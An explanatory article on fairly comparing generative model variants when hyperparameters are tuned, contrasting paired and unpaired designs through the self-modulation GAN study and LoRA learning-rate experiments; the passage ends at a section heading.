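# Comparing variants of a generative model fairly when hyperparameters are searched: paired designs, unpaired designs and best-of-sweep scores

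## What is being compared when a generative model is changed and tuned?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs, and then produces new examples that resemble them. Researchers often improve these models by making small changes, such as using a different layer, loss function or training schedule. To find out whether a change helps, they train the existing model, called the *baseline*, and the same model with that one change, called the *modification*, and compare their scores.

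Comparing two versions of a generative model is difficult because each version's score depends on choices the researcher makes by hand, such as how large a step the training algorithm takes, and on random numbers the computer draws along the way. A researcher can run both versions with identical choices and look at the differences, which is a *paired design*, or search for good choices for each version separately and compare the tuned results, which is an *unpaired design*. *On Self Modulation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chen, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) drew the distinction in these terms and applied both designs to one change in an image generator.

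### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea and likened it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* receives an image *x*, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts *D* to raise, and *G* to lower, the quantity

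$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when *D* gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when *D* gives generated images a low probability of being real. The algorithm updates the discriminator *k* times for every update of the generator. The researcher has to choose *k*, and Goodfellow and colleagues used *k* = 1 because it needed the least computation. The balance between the two networks' updates matters because a generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator can turn many different values of *z* into the same image.

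Diffusion models, which dominate recent work on image generation, are trained without an opposing network. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a fixed forward process that adds random noise to a training image step by step, and a network that learns to reverse this process. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly to remove it.

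### What FID measures

No generated image has a correct answer to check it against, so researchers usually score a large set of images at once. The standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed. They passed the real images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and recorded the output of its last pooling layer, which describes each image by 2,048 numbers, or features. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. That gives two clouds of points, and FID compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ, with *r* for real and *g* for generated:

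$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two means, which grows when generated images differ on average from real ones. The second term (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) compares how much the images vary in each feature and how the features vary together. With only one feature, the formula becomes (μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>g</sub>)² + (σ<sub>r</sub> − σ<sub>g</sub>)², where σ is the standard deviation, so too little variety raises the score as much as an equal amount of excess variety. Lower is better, and zero means that the means and covariances match.

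*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives an example of each term. The paper compares images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, with COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and reports an FID of 14.6. Almost a quarter of that distance lay along one direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The generated images were, on average, closer to the simple end than the real ones, which is a shift in the mean. Along another direction, a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor content, the means were the same but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the real ones.

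Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with increasing amounts of noise, blur and black rectangles, and FID rose steadily with the damage, so a large gap in FID usually reflects a visible difference. But FID scores a set of images rather than each image in it, so it can get worse while individual images improve. In Lee and Kim's experiments, extra denoising steps improved the images on ImageReward, a score for single images, but made FID against COCO worse. Two thirds of the rise in FID came from a further drift towards simple compositions. A model that merely stored the training images, the "memory GAN" described by Lucic, Kurach and colleagues in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), would also get a perfect FID score.

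Laboratories also compute FID in different ways. Some compare generated images with training images and others with test images, and the number of generated images varies too. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019) reports that the resulting mismatch exceeds 10% in some cases. A baseline score copied from another paper may therefore differ from the modified model's score for reasons unrelated to either model.

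### Settings, checkpoints and seeds

*Hyperparameters* are values that the researcher must supply because training does not learn them, such as the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of discriminator steps *k*. A *setting* is one choice of value for every hyperparameter, and a *sweep* is a set of training runs over several settings. A method's *search budget* is the number of settings tried for it, or the compute spent trying them.

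Kurach and colleagues ran a fairly typical sweep. They started with a grid, which includes every combination of the chosen values. They used three learning rates, two strengths of regularisation (a penalty or constraint that restrains the discriminator) and four combinations of *k* with the constants of Adam, a common training algorithm, which gave 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 settings. They then added a sequential search, in which a program proposes ten new settings at a time based on the FIDs obtained so far. They ran twelve rounds with one discriminator step and twelve with five, which added another 240 settings. Random search, the third common method, draws settings at random from chosen ranges.

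Some choices are made after training and are easy to forget, such as which *checkpoint*, or copy of the network's weights saved during training, to use as the final model. Heusel and colleagues computed FID every 1,000 updates for one type of GAN, and for some models it eventually started to rise again. Reporting the best checkpoint from such a run gives a lower, and therefore better, FID than reporting the last one.

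For diffusion models the weightiest late choice is the *guidance scale*. Many of these models take a label *c*, such as a breed of dog, along with the noisy image *z*. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a network to predict the noise ε both with the label and without it, and at each denoising step combined the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon}=(1+w)\,\varepsilon(z,c)-w\,\varepsilon(z).$$

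At *w* = 0 the model uses only the prediction with the label and runs unguided. (Other papers state the scale as 1 + *w*, so 1 means no guidance.) A larger *w* exaggerates what the label adds, which makes individual images more convincing but the set less varied. Changing *w* needs no retraining, yet it has a very large effect on FID. One of Ho and Salimans's models, generating 128 × 128 pixel images in 256 steps, had an FID of 7.27 at *w* = 0, 2.43 at *w* = 0.3 and 21.53 at *w* = 4.

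These choices also interact. High-quality diffusion models usually run on weights averaged over many points in training, and Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, found that the best averaging length depends very strongly on the guidance strength. They suspected that part of the gap between guided and unguided results in earlier papers came from averaging lengths that suited only one of the two. The setting therefore includes the guidance strength, the averaging length and the rule for picking a checkpoint, as well as the learning rate.

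The remaining source of difference is chance. A *seed* is a number that fixes a run's random draws. The *training seed* fixes the initial weights, the order in which the network sees the training images and, in a diffusion model, the noise added during training. The *sampling seed* fixes the noise from which generation starts. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same diffusion model 25 times, changing only the training seed, and scored each copy under ten sampling seeds. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Its standard deviation was 0.44 between retrained copies and 0.14 between repeated samples from one copy, a ratio of 3.2. When they retrained the model 24 times with all three training draws fixed, rounding differences in the hardware still altered the weights, but the standard deviation of FID between copies fell to about 0.05.

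Many papers give error bars over sampling seeds only. For example, *Learning When to Denoise* (2026) reports unguided FIDs of 2.364, 2.407 and 2.439 for a single checkpoint under three sampling seeds. These scores are useful for judging that checkpoint, but they don't measure how much FID varies between training runs with the same recipe, which is the larger uncertainty according to Dufour and colleagues' evidence.

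### One notation and a small example

*S*(*m*, *h*, *s*) is the score of method *m* at setting *h* with seed *s*, where *s* covers the whole run, from training to the images used to compute the score. Three other quantities follow from this score.

- *M*(*m*, *h*) is the median of *S*(*m*, *h*, *s*) over the seeds, meaning the middle score when one puts them in order.
- *M\**(*m*) is the *best-of-sweep score*, the minimum of *M*(*m*, *h*) over all settings *h* in the sweep.
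- Δ(*h*) = *M*(baseline, *h*) − *M*(modification, *h*) is the *paired difference*. Since a low FID is good, a positive Δ(*h*) favours the modification.

The table below contains invented numbers for eighteen training runs. Each of two methods has three settings, such as three learning rates, and three seeds per setting.

| Setting | Baseline, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 | Median | Modification, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 | Median | Δ(*h*) |
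|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 22 / 20 / 27 | 22 | 24 / 29 / 19 | 24 | −2 |
| *h*₂ | 31 / 38 / 30 | 31 | 27 / 26 / 35 | 27 | +4 |
| *h*₃ | 44 / 40 / 45 | 44 | 60 / 33 / 36 | 36 | +8 |

At *h*₁ the baseline's scores are 20, 22 and 27, so its median is *M*(baseline, *h*₁) = 22. The modification's scores are 19, 24 and 29, with a median of 24, so Δ(*h*₁) = 22 − 24 = −2. In the paired design, the modification is better at two of the three settings, with a mean difference of (−2 + 4 + 8) / 3 ≈ 3.3 FID points in its favour. In the unpaired design, each method is scored at its own best setting, which happens to be *h*₁ for both, and the baseline is better, with a median of 22 against 24.

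### Better in which sense?

Neither result is a mistake. They answer different questions, and the same eighteen runs can answer several more.

| Question | Baseline | Modification | Lower FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change help in an existing recipe that uses *h*₃? | 44 | 36 | modification |
| Does it help in an existing recipe that uses *h*₁? | 22 | 24 | baseline |
| Which method is better after tuning, by *M\**? | 22 | 24 | baseline |
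| Which is better on average over all nine runs? | 33.0 | 32.1 | modification |
| Which has the better median at its worst setting? | 44 | 36 | modification |
| Which has the better worst run? | 45 | 60 | baseline |
| Which has the better best run? | 20 | 19 | modification |

For someone with a working recipe and no money for a new search, the relevant comparison is the one in that recipe's row. If the recipe is *h*₃, the change is worth having, even though a team that can afford to tune would do better with the baseline at *h*₁. The worst case matters to someone who can train only once and needs that run to succeed. The answer then depends on whether "worst" refers to settings or to single runs. The modification performs better at a bad setting, but one of its runs ended at 60.

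Lucic and colleagues, who found that most GAN variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, held that there is no single right way to compare such models. They listed three sensible targets. The best score suits a claim to the record on a fixed data set, the average or median favours methods that do well in expectation, and the worst score favours robust methods. One can also combine them, for example by tuning first and then averaging several new runs at the chosen setting. Kurach and colleagues combined them differently, taking the median over five initialisations at each setting and then the lowest FID expected for a given budget.

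The last row of the table is the hardest to defend, because it gives each method credit for its luckiest seed. Milder forms of this practice appear in good papers. Karras and colleagues reported the minimum FID from three evaluations of the same model in the table that tracks their successive changes. Only the sampling seed varies between those evaluations, so the gain from picking the minimum is probably small compared with their improvements, which took FID from 8.00 to 2.56, but it would not be small compared with an improvement of a few hundredths of a point.

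No single target is right for every comparison, but once someone has made a claim, the claim determines the target. A claim that the modification "works without retuning" needs paired differences, and a claim that it "reaches a lower FID when tuned" needs best-of-sweep scores. A researcher who looks at the runs before choosing the question can pick one that favours either variant, since in the example four of the seven rows favour the modification and three the baseline. Even the mean paired difference leaves some room for this, because it depends on which settings are in the sweep. Removing *h*₃, a setting that nobody who had seen the results would use, lowers the mean from 3.3 to 1 but leaves both best-of-sweep scores unchanged.

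## What did the paired and unpaired designs show in the self-modulation study?

Chen and colleagues presented *self-modulation*, a small change to the generator of a GAN, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. They recommended adding it to almost any GAN. One good score would not be enough to support such a broad recommendation, particularly since Mario Lucic, one of the four authors, had led an earlier study in which most GAN variants reached similar scores with enough tuning. The group trained 1,440 models, half with self-modulation and half without, and compared the two halves in both a paired and an unpaired design.

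### What self-modulation changes

In an ordinary GAN the generator receives the noise vector *z* once, at its first layer, and every later layer works only on the output of the layer before it. Many generators of the time had *batch normalisation* between the layers. For each feature *h*, one of the numbers that a layer passes on, batch normalisation subtracts the feature's mean μ over the data, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then rescales and shifts the result:

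$$h'=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Training sets the scale γ and the shift β, which are then the same for every image. With self-modulation they depend on the noise from which the image starts:

$$h'=\gamma(z)\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta(z).$$

A small network with one hidden layer computes the scale, γ(*z*) = *V* max(0, *Uz* + *b*), and learns the weights *U*, *V* and *b* along with the rest of the generator. A second network of the same kind computes the shift. The generator can therefore strengthen a feature in one image and suppress it in another. Some earlier GANs used a separate scale and shift for each class of image, which requires labelled data. Self-modulation works without labels, though the generator can mix them into *z* first if they exist.

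The baseline was the same generator with ordinary batch normalisation. It was slightly smaller than the self-modulated generator, whose extra networks add weights. Chen and colleagues did not test a baseline enlarged by the same amount, so some of the gain could come from the added capacity.

### How the 1,440 models add up

Each model combined one option from every row of this table.

| Choice | Options |
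|---|---|
| Data set | CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object), CelebA-HQ (faces), LSUN-Bedroom (bedrooms), ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) |
| Loss | non-saturating, hinge |
| Architecture | ResNet, SNDCGAN |
| Restraint on the discriminator | spectral normalisation, gradient penalty of strength 1, gradient penalty of strength 10 |
| Adam constants and discriminator steps | (0, 0.9) with 1 step, (0, 0.9) with 2 steps, (0.5, 0.999) with 1 step |

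The two losses are alternative training objectives for the generator and discriminator. SNDCGAN is a plain stack of convolutional layers, while a ResNet has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty both limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change when the image changes slightly. Spectral normalisation does this by rescaling the weights and has no strength setting to choose. The gradient penalty adds a term to the loss, and researchers must choose how much that term counts.

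Spectral normalisation therefore has three settings and the gradient penalty has six. With two losses and two architectures, that gives 2 × 2 × (3 + 6) = 36 settings for each data set, or 144 across all four. Chen and colleagues ran each setting with five seeds for both methods, for a total of 144 × 5 × 2 = 1,440 runs.

To define the two designs formally, let *c* be one combination of data set, loss, architecture and type of restraint. There are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Let *H<sub>c</sub>* be the three or six remaining choices *h* within a combination, and let *M* be the median over seeds, as before. The unpaired design gives one difference between best-of-sweep scores for each combination,

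$$D(c)=\min_{h\in H_c}M(\text{baseline},c,h)-\min_{h\in H_c}M(\text{modification},c,h),$$

and the paired design gives one paired difference Δ(*c*, *h*) for each setting. A positive *D*, like a positive Δ, favours self-modulation. There are 32 values of *D* and 16 × 3 + 16 × 6 = 144 values of Δ. Even the unpaired design holds a good deal fixed, since both methods have the same data set, loss, architecture and type of restraint, and only *h* may differ between them. (Chen and colleagues list only the Adam constants and the discriminator steps as things they searched over. Their table has a single score for the gradient penalty, though, so the search presumably covered its two strengths as well.)

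### After tuning, 30 wins in 32

The table gives the tuned FIDs that Chen and colleagues reported, with the baseline first and self-modulation second.

| Restraint, architecture, loss | LSUN-Bedroom | CelebA-HQ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, ResNet, hinge | 27.75 → 22.62 | 30.02 → 27.03 | 28.14 → 26.93 | 86.23 → 78.31 |
| Gradient penalty, ResNet, non-saturating | 36.79 → 25.30 | 33.72 → 26.65 | 28.61 → 26.74 | 98.38 → 85.67 |
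| Gradient penalty, SNDCGAN, hinge | 119.59 → 110.86 | 68.51 → 55.63 | 36.24 → 33.58 | 116.25 → 90.67 |
| Gradient penalty, SNDCGAN, non-saturating | 134.13 → 120.73 | 131.89 → 125.44 | 37.12 → 33.70 | 122.74 → 101.40 |
| Spectral norm., ResNet, hinge | 17.10 → 14.32 | 26.15 → 24.50 | 20.08 → 18.54 | 78.62 → 68.90 |
| Spectral norm., ResNet, non-saturating | 17.50 → 14.80 | 30.22 → 26.27 | 23.81 → 20.63 | 120.82 → 80.48 |
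| Spectral norm., SNDCGAN, hinge | **38.31 → 48.07** | 27.20 → 22.51 | 26.33 → 24.66 | 90.01 → 75.87 |
| Spectral norm., SNDCGAN, non-saturating | **40.80 → 46.65** | 28.16 → 24.73 | 27.41 → 26.09 | 93.25 → 76.69 |

Self-modulation lowered FID in 30 of the 32 combinations, by between 4.3% and 33.4%. The abstract rounds this to 5% to 35% and leaves out the two cases, in bold above, where FID rose. Over all 32 combinations, the median reduction was about 12%.

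The two settings where self-modulation did worse both used SNDCGAN with spectral normalisation on LSUN-Bedroom. FID rose by 25% with the hinge loss and by 14% with the non-saturating loss. These increases are larger than many of the improvements in other settings, and they occurred with both loss functions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone training this kind of model on bedroom images should expect self-modulation to hurt, regardless of the other 30 results. Few people would choose this model, though, because the ResNet had a far lower FID on the same data with or without self-modulation.

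When each method may also choose its loss function, architecture and restraint, self-modulation no longer does worse than the baseline on any dataset. The best FID falls from 17.10 with the baseline to 14.32 with self-modulation on LSUN-Bedroom, from 26.15 to 22.51 on CelebA-HQ, from 20.08 to 18.54 on CIFAR-10 and from 78.62 to 68.90 on ImageNet. On CelebA-HQ, the baseline gets its best score with the ResNet architecture, while self-modulation gets its best with SNDCGAN.

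The appendix repeats the unpaired comparison with the Inception Score, an older measure that is higher when a classifier can label each image confidently and the set covers many labels. Self-modulation wins 29 of 32 combinations on that score, compared with 30 on FID. The result changes in five combinations: both LSUN-Bedroom losses become wins (5.85 against 4.82, and 5.73 against 4.39), and three wins become losses. FID is probably the better guide for bedrooms, since a set of bedroom pictures need not cover many object labels.

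### At fixed settings, 124 wins in 144

In the paired design, self-modulation had the lower median in 124 of the 144 comparisons (86%). Chen and colleagues published only this total. Their appendix gives standard errors for the tuned medians and details of the architectures but does not list the 144 differences, so readers cannot look up the result for a particular recipe.

The tuned results narrow down where the 20 failures can be. If the baseline wins a combination after tuning, it must also win the paired comparison at its own best setting, because self-modulation's score there can't be lower than self-modulation's minimum, which is already higher than the baseline's. Each of the two LSUN-Bedroom combinations therefore contains at least one failure. With three settings each, they contain at most six in total, so at least 14 of the 20 failures must be in combinations that self-modulation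 won after tuning. In those cases, a researcher who added self-modulation to an existing recipe and changed nothing else would have seen no improvement, although a new search would have found one.

The total also doesn't show how the 20 failures divide between data sets. If all but a few were on LSUN-Bedroom, self-modulation would have failed at about half of the 36 settings there and almost never elsewhere.

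### Why the study needed both designs

According to the abstract, self-modulation improves performance and "requires no additional parameter tuning". The 30 wins in 32 support the first claim for people who tune hyperparameters, and the 124 wins in 144 support the second.

Either count alone would have left an obvious objection. The unpaired design cannot rule out that self-modulated models reach a lower FID only at optimiser settings that nobody used for the baseline, in which case a researcher who added self-modulation to a working model could easily make it worse. The paired design counts bad settings as much as good ones, so a modification could win most of the 144 comparisons by fixing runs that fail without it and still add nothing to a well-tuned model.

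A follow-up paper, *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018), shows how much this matters. In it, Chen, Lucic and colleagues tested a different modification at the same nine combinations of restraint and optimiser setting. They gave the discriminator a second task, recognising whether an image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This time they published the results for every setting. The CIFAR-10 results below are mean FIDs over three seeds.

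| Restraint | Adam constants, discriminator steps | Baseline | With rotation task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, strength 1 | (0, 0.9), 1 | 121.05 | 25.80 | 95.25 |
| | (0, 0.9), 2 | 28.11 | 26.98 | 1.13 |
| | (0.5, 0.999), 1 | 78.54 | 25.89 | 52.65 |
| Gradient penalty, strength 10 | (0, 0.9), 1 | 188.52 | 28.48 | 160.04 |
| | (0, 0.9), 2 | 29.11 | 27.74 | 1.37 |
| | (0.5, 0.999), 1 | 117.67 | 25.22 | 92.45 |
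| Spectral normalisation | (0, 0.9), 1 | 87.86 | 19.65 | 68.21 |
| | (0, 0.9), 2 | 20.24 | 17.88 | 2.36 |
| | (0.5, 0.999), 1 | 86.87 | 18.23 | 68.64 |

The rotation task wins all nine comparisons on CIFAR-10 and all nine on ImageNet. The mean paired difference on CIFAR-10 is 60 FID points, but the best baseline and the best modified model are only 2.4 points apart. Nearly all of the mean difference comes from the six settings with one discriminator step, where the baseline barely trained. The modification is still useful in those settings because it prevents failed runs, but a researcher with a working baseline should not expect a 60-point improvement.

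Failing baselines probably explain some of self-modulation's 124 wins too, since two thirds of the 144 comparisons use one discriminator step. The rotation experiments used a ResNet with the hinge loss, which is also one of the models in the self-modulation study. The tuned baselines in the two papers score almost the same on CIFAR-10, at 20.24 and 20.08 with spectral normalisation and 28.11 and 28.14 with the gradient penalty, so the untuned baselines probably behaved similarly as well. The 48 comparisons with two steps would better show whether self-modulation helps when the baseline trains properly, but the paper does not report how many of those it won.

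A smaller experiment in the self-modulation paper partly fills this gap. Chen and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 500,000 generator updates instead of 100,000, at a single setting with two discriminator steps. Self-modulation lowered the median FID over three seeds from 60.4 to 53.7, or 11%, close to the 12% gain in the best tuned comparison at 100,000 updates. In a model that also used class labels, it lowered FID from 50.6 to 43.9. So, at least on ImageNet, self-modulation does more than rescue bad runs, and its benefit persisted with longer training.

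### What a count of wins leaves out

A sign test would greatly overstate the certainty of self-modulation's 124 wins in 144 comparisons, because it treats the comparisons as independent. It would put the chance of 124 or more wins at about 1 in 10¹⁹ if each comparison were a fair coin toss. Many comparisons use the same images and architecture and differ only in the loss function or one Adam constant, so whatever makes self-modulation work in one will tend to make it work in others. The same dependence shows in the two LSUN-Bedroom comparisons that self-modulation lost.

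Statisticians allow for this with a *design effect*, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of results in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. The 144 comparisons form eight groups of 18, and each group shares a data set and architecture. Chen and colleagues' figures are not enough to estimate ρ, but if it is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.3 = 6.1. The 144 comparisons then carry about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the probability of getting a result this lopsided by chance is one in several thousand. That is still strong evidence that self-modulation usually helps on these four data sets with these two architectures. It is much weaker evidence about "any GAN", the abstract's phrase, because more settings and seeds do not add new data sets. Self-modulation had the best tuned score on all four data sets, which would happen one time in 16 if each result were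 a coin toss.

A drop in FID from 134.13 to 120.73, where both sets of images are poor, also counts the same in a win count as a drop from 17.10 to 14.32. Settings for which the researcher tried more values also get more weight. The gradient penalty accounts for 96 of the 144 comparisons because it was tried at two strengths, but spectral normalisation led to a lower tuned FID in 31 of the 32 cases where the two can be compared directly. Most of the paired evidence therefore comes from models that a researcher would not have picked after seeing the results.

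### A narrow search

"After tuning" in this study means after trying three settings with spectral normalisation or six with the gradient penalty. In a much larger search, Kurach and colleagues, from the same group, had to try at least six settings to get FID below 100 with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty. But that search covered wide ranges. Chen and colleagues took their settings from published recipes, so their six are more likely to include a good one than six from a wide range. They also tried five discriminator steps and found them no better than two.

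The learning rate is a more serious omission. Chen and colleagues fixed it at 0.0002, which they took from the paper that introduced spectral normalisation. Later evidence suggests that this value suited the baseline well. *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a study of another GAN modification built on the same code, tried seven optimiser settings with learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.001. The best setting for the ResNet used 0.0002, as did the one that generally worked best for SNDCGAN. Nobody has shown that the same value is best with self-modulation, so if the fixed rate favoured either side, it was more likely the baseline. That makes the 30 wins somewhat more convincing, although a search over three settings is still not full tuning.

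Each run's score was that of its best checkpoint, which makes any run with a fluctuating FID look better. Chen and colleagues report that the final checkpoints follow the same pattern, but they don't give the figures. The medians have standard errors below 3% in most of the combinations, which is small compared with a typical gain of 12% but not with the smallest gains.

### Later tests of self-modulation

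The first recheck came from the rotation experiments, where Chen and colleagues also combined the rotation task with self-modulation. Adding self-modulation lowered FID from 17.11 to 15.65 on CIFAR-10, from 47.56 to 43.87 on ImageNet, from 13.66 to 13.30 on LSUN-Bedroom and from 26.11 to 24.36 on CelebA-HQ. The direction agrees with the earlier study on all four data sets, but each figure is the best of three seeds. After retraining each of their tuned GANs 50 times, Lucic and colleagues had warned against comparing best scores and recommended comparing the whole distribution instead. The gain of 0.36 on LSUN-Bedroom is too small to trust when each score is the best of three seeds.

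Tests in transformers, newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, gave mixed results. *ViTGAN* (2021) applied the noise-dependent scale and shift to layer normalisation, a relative of batch normalisation, and compared this with adding the noise information to the generator's input. On CIFAR-10, self-modulation was much better (FID 6.66 against 11.3) when a small network turned each patch into pixels, and slightly worse (15.1 against 14.3) when a single linear step did so. *Efficient generative adversarial networks using linear additive-attention Transformers* (2024) switched self-modulation on and off in a transformer with and without a particular shortcut in each block. Self-modulation lowered FID from 5.87 to 4.82 without the shortcut and raised it from 6.19 to 6.29 with it. Both papers give one FID per version, so the difference of 0.1 could easily be chance, but a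 gain of about one point in one design and none in the other suggests that self-modulation does not help every GAN.

Other researchers adopted the idea without isolating its effect. *Improved Transformer for High-Resolution GANs* (2021) replaced the scale and shift with an attention step in which the layers attend to the noise vector. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) used a sentence's meaning, along with the noise, to set the scale and shift.

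More recent work has moved away from batch normalisation in GANs. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built a simplified model with no normalisation layers and no modulation by the noise vector. They left out modulated normalisation for simplicity, while acknowledging that earlier papers had found it to improve FID considerably. They developed the model using something close to a paired design. They started from StyleGAN2, a GAN with an FID of 7.52 on a set of face images, and removed ten features at once, which raised FID to 12.46. They then brought it down to 7.05 in steps, keeping the original hyperparameters unless they had a reason to change them. They had to cut the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.00005 immediately, because one of the features they removed had rescaled the learning rates. They tuned only the final model, which reached an FID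 of 2.75 after full training, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

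## When do the paired and unpaired designs give opposite answers?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, self-modulation won 124 of 144 comparisons at fixed settings and 30 of 32 after tuning, so their two designs agreed. The designs can disagree only if the paired difference Δ(*h*) changes sign, meaning that the modification helps at some settings and hurts at others. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the modification's effect depends on the hyperparameters. The modification may move the best setting, for instance by making the network's updates larger, so that a lower learning rate works better. It may also change how much a poor setting worsens the score.

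### Two examples with four learning rates

The median FIDs in this table are invented. A positive Δ favours the modification, as before.

| Learning rate | Example 1: baseline | Modification | Δ | Example 2: baseline | Modification | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 60 | 50 | +10 | 40 | 48 | −8 |
| 0.0002 | 45 | 38 | +7 | 33 | 41 | −8 |
| 0.0004 | 28 | 30 | −2 | 30 | 33 | −3 |
| 0.0008 | 40 | 33 | +7 | 34 | 27 | +7 |
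| Mean Δ | | | +5.5 | | | −3 |
| Best of sweep | 28 | 30 | −2 | 30 | 27 | +3 |

In example 1, the modification wins three of the four pairs and improves FID by an average of 5.5 points across all four, but it loses to the baseline after tuning. Both methods work best at a learning rate of 0.0004, but the modification is less sensitive to a bad choice. Its worst FID is 20 points above its best, compared with 32 for the baseline. Adding the modification therefore improves FID by 7 to 10 points at the other three learning rates and worsens it by 2 at 0.0004.

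In example 2 the modification wins only one pair but is 3 points better after tuning, because its best learning rate is twice the baseline's. A researcher who adds it to a tuned baseline and changes nothing else will see FID rise from 30 to 33 and will probably drop the idea. Doubling the learning rate would have brought FID down to 27.

### The shared settings decide the paired result

Changing the range of the sweep can change the sign of the mean paired difference, even when both models stay the same. Suppose the sweep in example 2 also includes learning rates of 0.0016 and 0.0032, where the baseline scores 45 and 60 and the modification scores 31 and 42. The modification then wins three of the six pairs, and the mean difference moves from −3 to +3.3. If the sweep instead stops at 0.0004, the modification loses every pair, by 6.3 points on average.

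The best scores stay at 30 for the baseline and 27 for the modification when the sweep grows, but they are misleading if the sweep is too narrow. Without 0.0008, the modification's best score is 33, and the baseline seems to win even after tuning. A best score at the edge of a sweep is therefore a reason to extend the sweep.

Researchers often take their shared settings from earlier work on the baseline, and this favours the baseline. Let *h<sub>b</sub>* and *h<sub>m</sub>* be the best settings of the baseline and the modification, and let *D* again be the difference between their best-of-sweep scores. Neither method can do better at the other's best setting than at its own, so

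$$\Delta(h_b)\;\le\;D\;\le\;\Delta(h_m).$$

In example 2 these three numbers are −3, +3 and +7. A modification that beats the baseline at the baseline's best setting must also beat it after tuning, but one that loses there may just need a different setting. For the same reason, a win at settings tuned for the modification is weak evidence that it is better.

### Fine-tuning language models with LoRA

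The clearest real cases come from fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a particular task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by freezing each large weight matrix *W* and training two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *W*:

$$h=Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx.$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B*, and α is a scaling factor. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at the start of training.

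Researchers have proposed dozens of variants. Several change only the starting values. PiSSA takes them from the strongest components of *W*, MiLoRA from the weakest, and LoRA-GA from the gradient of the training loss. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked how 64 papers on such variants had chosen their hyperparameters. Forty-six used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, the rank and the batch size (the number of examples per update).

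They then retuned plain LoRA and nine variants, trying up to 16 learning rates. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other when each used its best learning rate. On three larger models, where they tested four of the variants, the gaps were between 0.43 and 1.81 points. They concluded that "improper learning rates give a false sense of LoRA advancements".

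Their results for one of these models, Gemma-3-1B, show how a false impression can arise. The scores are percentages of mathematics problems solved, averaged over three runs at a batch size of 128. Each method's best score is in bold.

| Learning rate | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 5.70 | 7.32 | 9.42 |
| 0.000020 | 6.95 | 9.57 | 11.80 |
| 0.000036 | 9.41 | 11.76 | 14.40 |
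| 0.000063 | 11.43 | 13.54 | 16.23 |
| 0.00011 | 13.68 | 16.02 | 18.60 |
| 0.00020 | 15.92 | 18.39 | 19.61 |
| 0.00036 | 18.58 | 19.70 | **20.65** |
| 0.00063 | 19.60 | **19.99** | 19.21 |
| 0.0011 | **20.32** | 19.53 | 16.91 |
| 0.0020 | 16.95 | 16.83 | 13.87 |
| 0.0036 | 0.09 | 7.45 | 6.28 |
| 0.0063 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.19 |

MiLoRA beats LoRA at ten of the twelve rates, and by 1.8 points on average over all twelve, but its best score is 0.33 points lower than LoRA's. This is the pattern of example 1, although the gap between the best scores is small enough to be chance (the standard deviations over three runs are 0.66 and 0.28). Tuning removes MiLoRA's lead, but there isn't enough evidence here to conclude that it puts LoRA ahead. Seven of MiLoRA's ten wins are also at rates where LoRA scores less than 70% of its best, which few people would use after a search.

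PiSSA is 4.9 points ahead of LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00011 and 3.4 points behind at 0.0011. A paper that used only one of these rates could report a large advantage for either method. With both methods tuned, PiSSA leads by 0.33 points, which again could be chance.

### Why the best learning rate moves

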